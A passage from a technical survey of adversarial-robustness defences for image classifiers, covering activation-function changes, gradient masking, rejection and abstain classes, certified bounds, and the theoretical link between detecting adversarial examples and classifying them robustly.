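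With α at 0.2, accuracy under attack on such a network rose from 49.12% to 50.37%, and clean accuracy fell from 84.59% to 84.32%. A variant centred on zero, which is closer to JumpReLU, reached 50.98% under attack but lowered clean accuracy to 84.06%. The gap in clean accuracy widened as the blocked range grew.

Amini and colleagues recognised that their operator masks gradients, so they ran two further tests. The operator raised accuracy against Square Attack, which uses no gradients, from 57.37% to 60.30%. They also wrote an adaptive attack that penalises changes to values inside the blocked range, to keep the attacker from wasting effort there. This attack lowered accuracy from 53.89% to 53.56%, still above the 51.56% achieved without the operator. But the penalty also discourages the attacker from pushing a blocked value across the threshold, where a small change has a large effect, and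 it does not restore the missing gradient.

Under AutoAttack, the operator raised the accuracy of the best network on RobustBench by 1.57 points. RobustBench later recorded a stronger search that lowered the measured accuracy by 2.18 points, so the apparent gain was smaller than the measurement error.

### A masked gradient with no change in the labels

Borji (2020), in *Harnessing adversarial examples with a surprisingly simple defense*, made an even simpler change to a trained network, multiplying the output of every ReLU by a constant of up to 100. On MNIST, constants of 10 and above completely stopped the fast gradient sign method.

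This can't be real robustness. In a network without offsets, multiplying the outputs of three successive ReLU layers by 100 multiplies every logit by a million. The order of the logits stays the same for every input, so every adversarial example still works. With offsets, the order may change for some inputs, but the logits still become enormous.

Borji suspected that the gradients had become too large to use, but vanishing gradients would explain the results at least as well. When the margin is huge, the softmax probability of the top class rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of the error becomes zero, and the attack leaves the image unchanged. Attacks that aim for a chosen wrong class keep a usable gradient in this situation, and they still partly worked. The steeper slope also made no difference against DeepFool, which compares logits and does not depend on their scale. Borji then trained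 a second network to imitate the logits of the first, and adversarial examples made on the copy severely reduced the original's accuracy.

### Bounding the logits

The bounded function that Kanai, Yamada and colleagues placed before softmax makes the logits small instead of large. Kanai and colleagues had noticed that CIFAR-10 networks lost nearly all their accuracy under attack once the norm of the logits exceeded about seven. The gradient shows why tanh, the obvious way to keep them small, doesn't help. If γ scales the output of tanh, pₖ is the softmax probability of class k, and yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the gradient of the training loss with respect to tanh's input zₖ is

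γ · (pₖ − yₖ) · (1 − tanh² zₖ)

Training can settle only where this product is zero. The middle factor is never zero, because logits between −γ and γ cannot produce a probability of exactly 0 or 1. The last factor reaches zero only when zₖ is infinite, so training keeps pushing the inputs to tanh away from zero.

Their replacement, which peaks at a finite input and then falls slowly back towards 1, reduced the average L∞ norm of the convolutional layers from 19.6 to 11.2 in a ResNet-18 with ordinary training. A small change in the input can still grow enormously when norms of that size are multiplied across all the layers, and the targeted attack still reduced this network's accuracy to zero.

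Kanai and colleagues checked for misleading gradients by putting tanh back while they computed the attack, then testing the resulting images on the original network. For perturbations below 10/255, this worked no better than attacking the original network directly. The check rules out only the falling part of the curve as a cause of misleading gradients.

A flatter loss did not make adversarially trained networks more robust either. When random noise was added to a few images, the loss of the adversarially trained ResNet-18 varied by 0.0068 with the bounded function and by 0.269 without it. The bounded function left the ResNet-18's accuracy against the targeted attack practically unchanged and slightly lowered a WideResNet's, from 51.6% to 51.0%.

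### Smooth activations in adversarial training

Making gradients easier to follow during adversarial training can improve robustness. Adversarial training uses gradients both to create the adversarial examples and to update the weights, but ReLU's slope changes abruptly from 0 to 1 at zero. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this abrupt change does harm, using a ResNet-50 with ε at 4/255 on ImageNet, a set of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

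They kept ReLU in the network but replaced its slope, in the gradient calculation only, with that of a smooth curve called parametric softplus:

f(x) = (1/α) · log(1 + e^(αx)), with α = 10

| Slope used to create examples | Slope used to update weights | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | ReLU | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Smooth | ReLU | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| ReLU | Smooth | 69.4% | 35.8% |
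| Smooth | Smooth | 68.9% | 36.9% |

All four are ordinary ReLU networks once training ends, and all faced the same 200-step attack. The gain of 3.9 points must therefore come from the weights found in training, not from a smoother activation at test time. The smooth slope also helped an attacker, lowering the accuracy of a ReLU network with ordinary training from 16.9% to 12.9% under a one-step attack. This suggests that even plain ReLU makes gradient-based attacks slightly less effective.

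Using the smooth curve in the network itself raised accuracy under attack to 38.7%. Swish raised it to 42.3%, with clean accuracy of 69.7%. A version that outputs zero for all negative inputs, as ReLU does, still reached 40.3%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on letting negative signals through. When Xie and colleagues ran longer attacks on the Swish network, its accuracy fell from 48.7% after five steps to 42.7% after 50 and 42.3% after 200. A perturbation of 16/255 defeated the network completely. A network with usable gradients should behave this way, although all these attacks rely on gradients.

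The effect of the choice of activation function is less predictable on CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, Xie and colleagues found gains of 0.7 to 2.3 points for three smooth functions, but Swish did worse than ReLU and had a training error 4.1 points higher. Swish beat ReLU by 0.8 points in Amini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, which used a different form of adversarial training. The ranking can also change with the attack used for testing. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, the smooth function CELU overtook ReLU when projected gradient descent with many steps generated the adversarial examples.

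*Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* offers an explanation based on how sharply an activation bends, measured by its largest absolute second derivative. This value is 0.5 for Swish and effectively infinite for ReLU. Across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked when it was between 4 and 10. An activation that bends too gently makes the network nearly linear and limits what it can learn, while with one that bends too sharply, training seems to find solutions that generalise less well. On a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, ReLU scored 51.37% and Swish 48.08%, but a version of Swish with a maximum second derivative of 7 scored 54.79% and also had the highest clean accuracy, at 87.24%.

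These figures come from one training run per setting, and the preferred range may not hold for larger datasets. In Xie and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, ordinary Swish beat parametric softplus by 3.6 points, even though softplus's maximum curvature of 2.5 is much closer to the range that worked best on CIFAR.

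## An extra output class for adversarial inputs

A digit classifier with ten outputs labels every image as a digit, even if the image is random noise or an attacker has altered it. Adding a rejection class as an eleventh output gives the classifier an alternative, which changing the activation function does not. If it assigns an altered 4 to the rejection class, the system can ask for another image or pass the case to a person.

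### Training a class on adversarial examples

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, began with a statistical test that compares two batches of inputs. It could usually tell a batch of about 50 adversarial examples from ordinary data, but it could not pick out individual images. They therefore trained the classifier itself to do so, in four steps:

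1. Train a base model on the ordinary data, which has N classes.
2. Generate adversarial examples from the training images, using the base model.
3. Label all of these examples as class N+1.
4. Train a new model on batches that are two-thirds ordinary images and one-third adversarial examples.

Unlike adversarial training, this method generates its examples only once, before the new model exists.

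They tested the new model with the fast gradient sign method and a saliency-map attack, both with full access to its parameters. The saliency-map attack repeatedly picks the pixel that does most to change the label, and so alters only a few. The results on MNIST depended heavily on which attack had supplied the training examples:

| Attack used in training | Attack used in the test | Sent to the new class | Misclassified |
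|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | Fast gradient sign | 99.91% | 0.08% |
| Saliency map | Saliency map | 83.76% | 16.22% |
| Saliency map | Fast gradient sign | 96.6% | 2.95% |
| Fast gradient sign | Saliency map | 9.63% | 90.37% |

A class trained only on fast gradient sign examples missed 90% of the saliency-map examples. This is probably because a fast gradient sign step with ε near 0.28 turns much of a digit's black background grey, so the network can recognise these examples from the background alone. The saliency-map attack leaves most of the background black.

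Adding the new class slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary digits, from 99.2% to between 98.0% and 98.8%, and the model wrongly rejected about 0.5% of unaltered test images. On a set of Android apps described by 955 yes-or-no features, the rejection class caught few saliency-map examples, but the attacker had to change an average of 5.8 features instead of 2.3 to disguise a malicious app.

The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) pointed out that these tests used small models with few classes. It also objected that the defender needs examples of an attack before training, which leaves the model open to new attacks.

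### Rejection in proportion to the perturbation

Grosse and colleagues gave every adversarial example the same label, however small the change. Hosseini, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems*, thought this would harm accuracy, because ordinary test images also differ slightly from the training images. They called their extra class NULL and gave each perturbed image a NULL probability that rises with the size of the perturbation.

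They measured the size of a perturbation by the share of pixels changed, a form of the L0 norm, which counts the entries that differ. To decide how much change should count as suspicious, they trained the network on clean images for one pass through the data, then altered each image in a separate validation set pixel by pixel until the network misclassified it. The NULL probability for a perturbation of size ε is the fraction of these images that the network misclassified after a change smaller than ε.

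A training image's NULL probability depends on the share of its pixels that have been changed. It rises from 0 for an untouched image to 1 at the share where the network has misclassified every validation image. If the network misclassifies 60% of validation images by the time 5% of their pixels have changed, any training image with 5% of its pixels changed gets a NULL probability of 0.6. Hosseini and colleagues estimated this function once and kept it fixed for the rest of training.

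The main training lasted 200 passes. Each time an image came up, the network trained on either the clean version or a perturbed one, with equal probability. The perturbed version had a random number of changed pixels, from one up to the number at which the NULL probability reaches 1. Hosseini and colleagues generated it against the current network, choosing changes that pushed the output towards an even spread over the valid classes. The perturbed images therefore changed as the network did, unlike the examples in Grosse and colleagues' method.

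The network learns from a target vector, the list of probabilities it should output for a given image. For a clean image, the true class gets a probability q slightly below 1, and the other K − 1 valid classes share the rest equally. This common technique, label smoothing, discourages overconfidence. For a perturbed image with NULL probability p, the targets are

true class: q(1 − p)
each other valid class: (1 − q)(1 − p) / (K − 1)
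NULL: p

With ten classes, q = 0.9 and p = 0.6, the true class gets 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, each of the nine other classes gets 0.1 × 0.4 / 9, or about 0.0044, and NULL gets 0.6. The correct answer for this image is therefore NULL. With p = 0.4, the true class would get 0.54, which is still more than NULL's 0.4. The true class and NULL get equal values when p = q/(1 + q), which is about 0.47 for q = 0.9. The network therefore learns to keep the original label for small changes and to reject images with larger ones.

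The method had little effect on clean accuracy. On MNIST it reached 99.46%, compared with 99.35% for an ordinary network of the same structure. On a 43-class set of German traffic signs, it reached 97.37%, compared with 97.77% for the ordinary network. If a wrongly rejected image counts as an error, the method rejected at most 0.54% of the clean digits and 2.63% of the clean signs.

Hosseini and colleagues then tested transfer attacks. Each attacker trained a substitute model on 150 labelled digits or 250 labelled signs, including validation images, and some could also query the defended network. On MNIST, no adversarial example transferred to the defended network, whereas 66% of examples aimed at a specific wrong digit transferred to an ordinary network at a perturbation of 10% of the maximum. On traffic signs, the transfer rate to the defended network was near zero for L0 changes and below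 10% for L∞ changes, and moderate perturbations caused most of the remaining errors.

These results don't show how well the defence works against attackers who have the network's parameters. The substitute models were also weak because they had so little training data. Queries helped less than usual because the defended network classified most of them as NULL and revealed little about the boundaries between its valid classes.

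### Carlini and Wagner's test of the extra class

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt Grosse and colleagues' defence in their study of ten detection schemes. They trained the new class on adversarial examples from their own, stronger attack and tested the defence against attackers with different levels of knowledge.

When the attacker ignored the defence and made adversarial examples using the base model, the retrained MNIST network assigned 98.5% of them to the new class. It classified about half of the rest correctly, so fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded.

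When the attacker targeted the defended model directly, every attack succeeded. The average L2 distance between the original image and the adversarial example rose only about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26, which is a smaller increase than simple training on Gaussian noise produced.

A third attacker knew about the defence but lacked the trained model, and had half of the training data while the defender had the other half. Attacks built on this attacker's own copy of the model succeeded 98% of the time, with an average distance of 5.3. The same procedure had the same success rate against undefended networks, with an average distance of 5.1. The N+1 class therefore gave almost no protection even when the model's parameters stayed secret. Carlini and Wagner did not test NULL labelling, and this attacker had far more data than the ones Hosseini and colleagues considered.

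On CIFAR-10, even when attackers ignored the extra class, the model had to reject 40% of ordinary images to catch 70% of adversarial examples. Attackers who targeted the defended model needed changes less than 5% larger than without the defence. Grosse and colleagues had not claimed robustness on CIFAR-10. They later added a note to their paper accepting that optimisation-based attacks defeat the method, but pointing out that these attacks take more computation.

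### Why the new class is easy to avoid

The extra class covers the kind of adversarial examples it was trained on. Those examples were generated from the base model, and retraining produces a different model with different decision boundaries. If inputs had only two dimensions, a strip assigned to the extra class between the 4s and the 9s would block every path from one to the other. An MNIST image has 784 pixels that can change independently, so there are far more paths, and the training examples cover only some of them.

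The extra class also makes the attacker's task only slightly harder. For a network to classify an altered 4 as a 9, the logit for 9 has to exceed those of the nine other digits. A rejection class adds one more logit to exceed, and many tiny changes to the input can lower it just as they can any other. NULL labelling has the same weakness in principle, although its adversarial examples are updated as the network changes during training. Later designs instead train an abstain class against a worst-case bound, or use a Lipschitz bound to determine which inputs to reject, and can prove that some inputs are safe.

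Some of the success on MNIST probably comes from the dataset itself. Carlini and Wagner found that another detector that worked well on MNIST relied on pixels near the edge of the image, which are almost always black in real digits but slightly grey in typical adversarial examples. An attacker could remove this difference by leaving those pixels unchanged. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and the detector did not separate ordinary images from adversarial ones. A network with a rejection class could easily learn the same shortcut, which would help explain why it did so much worse on CIFAR-10.

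Carlini and Wagner also found that putting the detector in a separate network did not help. The scheme they tested leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a second network to distinguish ordinary images from adversarial ones. On MNIST, it detected 98% of attacks aimed only at the classifier but none that targeted both networks. The images that fooled both were an average distance of 2.31 from the originals.

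### The cost of false alarms

Because attacks are usually rare, a rejection class can be nearly useless even if it catches most of them. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 images are adversarial. At the rates measured on CIFAR-10, the system would reject 70 adversarial images and 3,960 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the same 70 detections would come with 99 false alarms, and a person might reasonably check all 169.

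A detector's overall accuracy does not show this difference, so Carlini and Wagner recommended reporting at least the share of attacks it catches when it rejects 1% of ordinary inputs. They also showed how much the choice of attack affects the result. One detector, which reads the internal layers of a CIFAR-10 network, caught 99% of examples from simple attacks. Against their stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary images, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

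How much a false alarm matters depends on the application. Hosseini and colleagues gave the example of medical diagnosis, where rejecting a sample may mean another test but accepting a manipulated one could harm the patient. They also suggested that a self-driving car could hand control to the driver when it receives a suspicious input. Frequent false alarms would make that impractical, and an attacker might trigger a handover on purpose.

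### A null class trained without attack examples

Roos (2020), in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, trained a null class without adversarial examples, which avoids having to know the attack in advance. Roos aimed to shrink each digit's region so that an altered image would leave its own region without entering another.

Roos first demonstrated this on three-pixel images, classified by whether brightness rose or fell across two neighbouring pixels. A normally trained network divided the whole space of possible images between the two classes, so their regions touched. When random noise labelled as null replaced half of the training images, each region shrank to fit closely around the real examples.

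Noise can cover a three-dimensional space, but it can't cover the more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible MNIST images. Roos therefore added two other kinds of null image: averages of two different digits, and digits cut into square tiles and shuffled. Half of the training images were null, and Roos trained 30 networks for each combination of null types.

Clean accuracy stayed at about 99%. The fast gradient sign method generated the adversarial images from an undefended network, using the smallest ε that fooled it. When these images were transferred to networks with a null class, training on noise alone helped only slightly. Training on averaged digits protected well up to an ε of about 0.6, training on shuffled digits worked from about 0.5 upwards, and networks trained on both made almost no wrong classifications at any ε.

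Roos explained the effect of the averaged digits geometrically. Because MNIST images are almost purely black and white, each digit lies near a corner of the space of possible images. The fast gradient sign method moves the digit away from that corner along one of the faces, which is also where most averages of two digits lie. This explanation would not apply to CIFAR-10, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

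The best networks sent nearly all images with an ε above 0.1 to the null class, although people could still read many of them easily. All of these tests count such a rejection as a success, but it would also satisfy an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working. Roos did not test an attacker with access to the defended network, and suggested trying stronger attacks and realistic photographs next.

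### Null labels against attackers who can query the network

A system can also return a null label without training a class for it. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) proposed a defence called BUZz, in which up to eight networks vote. Each network has its own secret transformation, which resizes the image and changes its pixel values before the network receives it. If the networks disagree, the answer is null. In a simpler version, a single ordinary network returns null whenever its confidence falls below a threshold.

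They also proposed a measure that combines the costs in accuracy and security. If p is the undefended network's clean accuracy, γ the drop caused by the defence, and α the attack's success rate on images that the defended system would otherwise classify correctly, the total loss is

δ = p − (p − γ)(1 − α) = γ + (p − γ)α

On CIFAR-10, the eight-network version, which used secret transformations, had p = 0.93, γ = 0.17 and α = 0.07, so δ = 0.17 + 0.76 × 0.07, or about 0.22. It therefore gave an acceptable answer to 71% of images under attack, counting rejections as acceptable. A single ordinary network with a confidence threshold of 0.99 did almost as well, scoring 70% with γ = 0.14 and α = 0.11. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the threshold gave only limited protection.

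These figures apply only to attackers who don't have the model's parameters. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledged that an attacker could get past a threshold by aiming for high-confidence errors.

A follow-up, *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020), compared nine defences under adaptive black-box attacks, in which the attacker trained the substitute on each defence's own outputs. On CIFAR-10, seven of the nine raised the share of attacked images handled correctly by less than 25 percentage points over an undefended network under every attack. The other two were the defences that can return a null label.

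With eight networks, one of them, BUZz, gained 66.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 80.9 on Fashion-MNIST against an attacker with all of the training data, but lost 17.1 and 15.8 points of clean accuracy, respectively. The other, The Odds are Odd, adds random noise to several copies of an image and checks whether the logits react as they would for an ordinary image. Averaged over attackers with different amounts of training data, it gained 19.3 points on CIFAR-10 but only 2.3 on Fashion-MNIST. How well its statistical test works evidently depends on the dataset, and earlier work had already shown that an attacker who knows the model's parameters can evade it.

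Mahmood and colleagues suggested that null labels help because they deprive the attacker of training data. Their substitutes had no null class, so the attacker had to discard every image the defence rejected. This may have made the attacks weaker than necessary. Hosseini and colleagues found that substitutes with a NULL class worked slightly better. In Grosse and colleagues' MNIST tests, 6.7% of saliency-map examples succeeded when the substitute had the extra class, compared with 2.7% when it did not.

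The 2020 comparison also left out query-only attacks, on the grounds that even slight randomness in a defence can defeat them. That reasoning does not apply to BUZz, whose secret transformations are the same for every query.

### A separate verifier in 2026

Researchers have continued to propose detectors. Some designs from 2025 measure how strongly a perturbation affects each layer, and others apply statistical tests to a sequence of inputs. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested a new detector and four older methods against attacks that targeted each one directly.

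Their system keeps the original classifier and adds a second network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of it. The verifier then trains on adversarial examples designed to fool both networks, with their correct labels. This is essentially adversarial training applied to the second network. When an image arrives, the classifier chooses a label and the system calculates

rejection score = 1 − (the verifier's probability for that label)

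It rejects the image if the score is above a threshold, which Vashagh and Razavi-Far set separately for each class so that the system would reject about 5% of ordinary images.

The test used only adversarial examples that had already made the classifier choose a specific wrong label. The table shows how many of them the system accepted on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). The last column gives the result for a plain confidence threshold on the classifier.

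| Dataset | Ordinary images rejected | L∞ attacks accepted | L2 attacks accepted | L∞ attacks accepted by a confidence threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6% | 57.2% | 95.6% | 99.4% |
| SVHN | 5.1% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 97.2% |
| STL-10 | 5.3% | 51.3% | 37.6% | 99.9% |

The confidence threshold, which had worked well against transferred examples on CIFAR-10, detected almost no attacks designed to evade it. The other three older detectors, which used the logits or the network's internal activity, accepted 97% to 100% of attacks.

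The verifier did better, but it still accepted more than half of the L∞ attacks, which had the usual limit of 8/255. Two L∞ attacks not used in its training gave almost the same results. The L2 attacks were a much harsher test because their limit was 3.0, six times the usual one for CIFAR-10. At the 1% false-positive rate that Carlini and Wagner recommended, the verifier caught only 21.5% of the L∞ attacks on CIFAR-10.

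Most of the improvement came from training the verifier on attacks aimed at it. In a separate experiment, removing that step raised the share of CIFAR-10 attacks the system accepted from 53.8% to 99.8%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far also used patterns of activity inside the classifier to make the training examples resemble genuine members of the wrong class. This improved the verifier's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but made detection worse, raising the share of L∞ attacks the system accepted from 51.1% to 57.2%.

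On CIFAR-10, the verifier therefore stopped about 43% of the attacks that fooled the classifier, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood 45.8% of attacks in 2017. The two tests differ, partly because it is harder to make a network choose a specific wrong label than to cause any error, but the verifier shows no clear advantage over adversarial training.

In theory, too, we shouldn't expect detection to be much easier than classification. Vashagh and Razavi-Far cite a 2022 paper in which Florian Tramèr proved that a robust detector can be used to build a robust classifier. Suppose a system accepts a test image x with the correct label, and either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of it. If an altered image x′ lies within ε/2 of x, we can search all the images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts, and use its label. The search must succeed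 because x is one of those images, and the label must be correct because all of them lie within ε of x.

A rejection class that worked against every change up to ε would therefore also give us, in principle, a classifier that is correct for every change up to ε/2, although the search would take far too long in practice. So a claim of near-perfect detection deserves about as much suspicion as a claim of near-perfect robust classification at half the perturbation size.

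## Abstain classes trained with a worst-case bound

With the N+1 and NULL classes, the designer decides in advance which altered images belong in the extra class. Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, instead let the network learn this during training. Their classifier can give an altered image either its true label or an extra "abstain" label, and both count as a success. An unaltered image must still get its true label.

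### A loss that accepts two answers

This goal involves two kinds of error. The clean error is the share of unaltered test images that the network misclassifies or abstains on. The adversarial error is the share for which some perturbation within ε produces a wrong label without making the network abstain. A network that always abstains has an adversarial error of zero but a clean error of 100%, so Laidlaw and Feizi minimise a weighted sum:

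clean error + λ · adversarial error

Training needs smooth substitutes for both. For clean images they use the ordinary training loss. For perturbed images they tried two losses, where p_y is the probability of the true class and p_a that of the abstain class:

ℓ₁ = −log(p_y + p_a)
ℓ₂ = (−log p_y) · (−log p_a)

Suppose the true class has probability p_y = 0.1 and the abstain class has probability p_a = 0.8. Adversarial training would give this image a loss of −log 0.1, or 2.30. ℓ₁ is only 0.11 and ℓ₂ is 0.51, because the network is close to abstaining.

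Projected gradient descent generates the perturbed images, as in adversarial training. The attack has to avoid both the true and abstain classes, so it maximises the gap between the highest wrong logit and the larger of the true and abstain logits. Networks trained against this attack were weak against a variant that starts with the true class alone and gradually adds the abstain class, and networks trained against the variant were weak against the original attack. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore chose between the two at random during training. They also reduced the step size as the attack progressed, because full-size steps sometimes jumped over narrow gaps between the true class's region and the abstain region.

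They compared the learned abstain class with a simple margin rule, under which an adversarially trained classifier abstains on any image within distance γ of a decision boundary. Let F(r) be the share of clean images that the classifier misclassifies or places less than r from a boundary. For γ up to ε, the rule's clean error is F(γ) and its adversarial error is at most F(ε − γ), because an attacker has to push the image more than γ past the boundary to get a wrong label accepted.

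The results below are for CIFAR-10 with ε at 8/255. The margin rule with γ = 0 is plain adversarial training.

| Method | Clean images correct | Clean images abstained on | Clean images wrong | Adversarial error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin rule, γ = 0 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| Margin rule, γ = 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
| Margin rule, γ = 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
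| Learned, ℓ₁, λ = 1/2 | 82.1% | 3.7% | 14.2% | 55.2% |
| Learned, ℓ₁, λ = 1 | 68.1% | 30.0% | 1.8% | 35.8% |
| Learned, ℓ₂, λ = 1/2 | 64.4% | 34.3% | 1.3% | 28.2% |
| Learned, ℓ₂, λ = 1 | 52.8% | 46.5% | 0.8% | 12.1% |

Abstaining cut the adversarial error substantially, but only when the network also abstained on about a third of clean images. Some of those abstentions replaced wrong answers. Compared with plain adversarial training, the network with ℓ₂ and λ = 1/2 reduced the share of clean images classified correctly by 12.7 percentage points and the share misclassified by 21.6 points.

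The learned class was only slightly better than the margin rule with γ = 4/255. Its main advantage is speed, because the margin rule requires an attack on every incoming image to measure how close the boundary is. The learned networks also faced a harsher test, with six attacks instead of one. For the network with ℓ₂ and λ = 1/2, the best single attack succeeded on 22.3% of images and the six together on 28.2%. Since different attacks succeeded on different images, a seventh would probably succeed on more, so the true adversarial error is likely to be above 28.2%.

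### Interval bound propagation

A bound that covers every perturbation removes this uncertainty. Interval bound propagation calculates bounds layer by layer, giving each unit a range that contains its value for every image within ε of the original.

Take a unit that computes z = 2x₁ − x₂, where x₁ lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3]. The smallest possible z combines the smallest x₁ with the largest x₂, giving 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5. The largest is 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1, so z lies in [0.5, 1.1]. For a whole layer it is easier to track the midpoint m and half-width r of each range:

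new midpoint = W · m + b
new half-width = |W| · r

where |W| is the weight matrix with its minus signs removed. In the example, the midpoints 0.5 and 0.2 give 0.8, and the two half-widths of 0.1 give 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which is the same range. ReLU then acts on both ends of the range. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

The ranges are always valid but can be much too wide. Suppose a second unit computes v = 2x₁ + x₂, which lies in [0.9, 1.5]. The difference v − z is 2x₂, so v is always larger, by 0.2 to 0.6. But if the next layer computes v − z, subtracting the ranges gives [0.9 − 1.1, 1.5 − 0.5], or [−0.2, 1.0], which doesn't establish which is larger. The range calculation ignores the fact that both units depend on the same x₁. This error builds up with depth, so the bounds usually prove nothing useful unless the network is trained on them.

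### A certified abstain class

Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, combined interval bounds with an abstain class. Without such a class, a certificate requires the true class's logit z_y to stay above every wrong class's logit z_k throughout the permitted range. With an abstain logit z_a, the condition for each wrong class is weaker:

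max(z_y − z_k, z_a − z_k) ≥ 0 at every point in the range

The network may switch between the true label and abstaining as the image changes. Suppose z_y − z_k is 0.5 + u and z_a − z_k is 0.5 − u, where u ranges from −1 to 1. Each difference falls to −0.5 at one extreme, so neither class beats k everywhere. But the two differences always average 0.5, so at least one of them is always positive. The verifier searches for a weighted average like this that stays at or above zero over the whole range.

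The training loss has three parts:

L = L_robust + λ₁ · L_abstain + λ₂ · L_clean

L_robust is the worst-case loss when only the true label counts as correct. L_abstain is the worst-case value of the smaller of two losses, one for the true label and one for abstaining. L_clean is the ordinary loss on unaltered images. Interval bounds replace L_robust and L_abstain with upper limits, whereas the attacks in Laidlaw and Feizi's training could underestimate the worst case.

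### Why several abstain classes can help

*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to several abstain classes, because the images a network should reject may lie in separate regions. In the paper's one-dimensional example, real data cluster around 0, and adversarial data, two-thirds of the total, cluster around −10 and 10. Each class's score is a straight line in x, so a single abstain class can score higher than the real class only on one side of a threshold. The best threshold is 5 (or −5), which misses one adversarial cluster and gives an error of about 34%. With two abstain classes, one can reject inputs below −5 and the other inputs above 5, and the error falls below 1%.

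A single abstain class could replace several if the network had an extra layer that took the largest of several abstain scores, but the extra layer would make interval bounds looser. In a test on 400 points, Baharlouei and colleagues could not verify 13 for a small network with two abstain classes, compared with 21 for the equivalent network with one abstain class and an extra layer.

Training does not always use the additional classes. If both abstain classes in the one-dimensional example start on the right, the one with the lower threshold already rejects everything the other would. Training then moves that threshold to about 5 and stops, because no small change to either class reduces the error. On CIFAR-10, a shallow network did better with four abstain classes than with one, but with ten it did worse than with one, as several of them became redundant.

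To prevent this, Baharlouei and colleagues penalise idle classes. For each image and each wrong class, the verifier's weighted average gives a weight η₀ to the true class and η₁ to η_M to the M abstain classes, and the weights add up to 1. If η̄ₘ is the average weight of class m over a batch of images, the penalty is

μ · Σₘ max(0, γ/(M + 1) − η̄ₘ)²

In this formula, γ sets the minimum share that each class should have, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. A class above the minimum adds nothing to the penalty. With the penalty, performance stayed almost constant from four to ten abstain classes, but it was only about as good as the best result without the penalty, which used four classes. The penalty therefore mainly removes the need to find the right number of abstain classes.

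### Certified results on CIFAR-10

Baharlouei and colleagues compared six-layer networks given the same kind of training with no abstain class, one, or several. They used interval bounds to prove that every perturbation of an image leads to the true label or an abstention. Certified error is the share of images without such a proof.

| ε | Abstain classes | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|
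| 8/255 | None | 50.51% | 68.44% |
| 8/255 | One | 55.60% | 63.63% |
| 8/255 | Several | 56.72% | 61.45% |
| 16/255 | None | 68.97% | 78.12% |
| 16/255 | One | 66.37% | 67.92% |
| 16/255 | Several | 66.25% | 64.57% |

At 8/255, one abstain class lowered the certified error by 4.8 points but raised the clean error by slightly more, 5.1 points. At 16/255, it lowered the certified error by 10.2 points and the clean error by 2.6. Using several abstain classes lowered the certified error by another 2.2 points at 8/255 and 3.4 points at 16/255.

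Abstaining on an unaltered image does not add to the certified error, which is why the certified error can be lower than the clean error in the last row. The difference means this network abstains on at least 1.7% of clean images, and the real rate could be much higher.

β-CROWN, a slower verifier, splits the problem into cases according to whether uncertain units are on or off. It reduced the certified error with several abstain classes to 57.55% at 8/255 and 62.81% at 16/255. These figures are not comparable with the rows for one class or none, which used interval bounds. In another experiment, projected gradient descent fooled a network with several abstain classes and nearly the same clean error (56.44%) on 60.29% of images, which is hard to reconcile with the 57.55%. A network's error under attack cannot exceed a valid certified error, so either the two networks differed despite their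 similar clean errors or one of the figures is wrong.

All of these networks misclassify or abstain on more than half of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. Training took 3,200 passes through the data. Baharlouei and colleagues acknowledge that the method is still limited to small datasets, and they expect that datasets with many classes might need far more abstain classes.

### The limit on what rejection can gain

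*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a slow classifier that is robust at ε/2 and has clean accuracy no lower than the detector's. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors in a message can correct half as many.

Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε, by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. Suppose an attacker moves an image x by ε to x′ and the detector accepts x′ with a wrong label. Then every image within ε/2 of x′ has that wrong label, including the midpoint between x and x′. But the midpoint is also within ε/2 of x, so the classifier was not robust at x. This detector is Laidlaw and Feizi's margin rule with γ = ε/2. Its clean accuracy can fall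 as low as the classifier's robust accuracy, because it rejects clean images that lie near a boundary.

This construction also needs an exhaustive search, but a certified classifier can approximate it with little computation by abstaining whenever its proof fails. GloRo networks do much the same using a Lipschitz bound.

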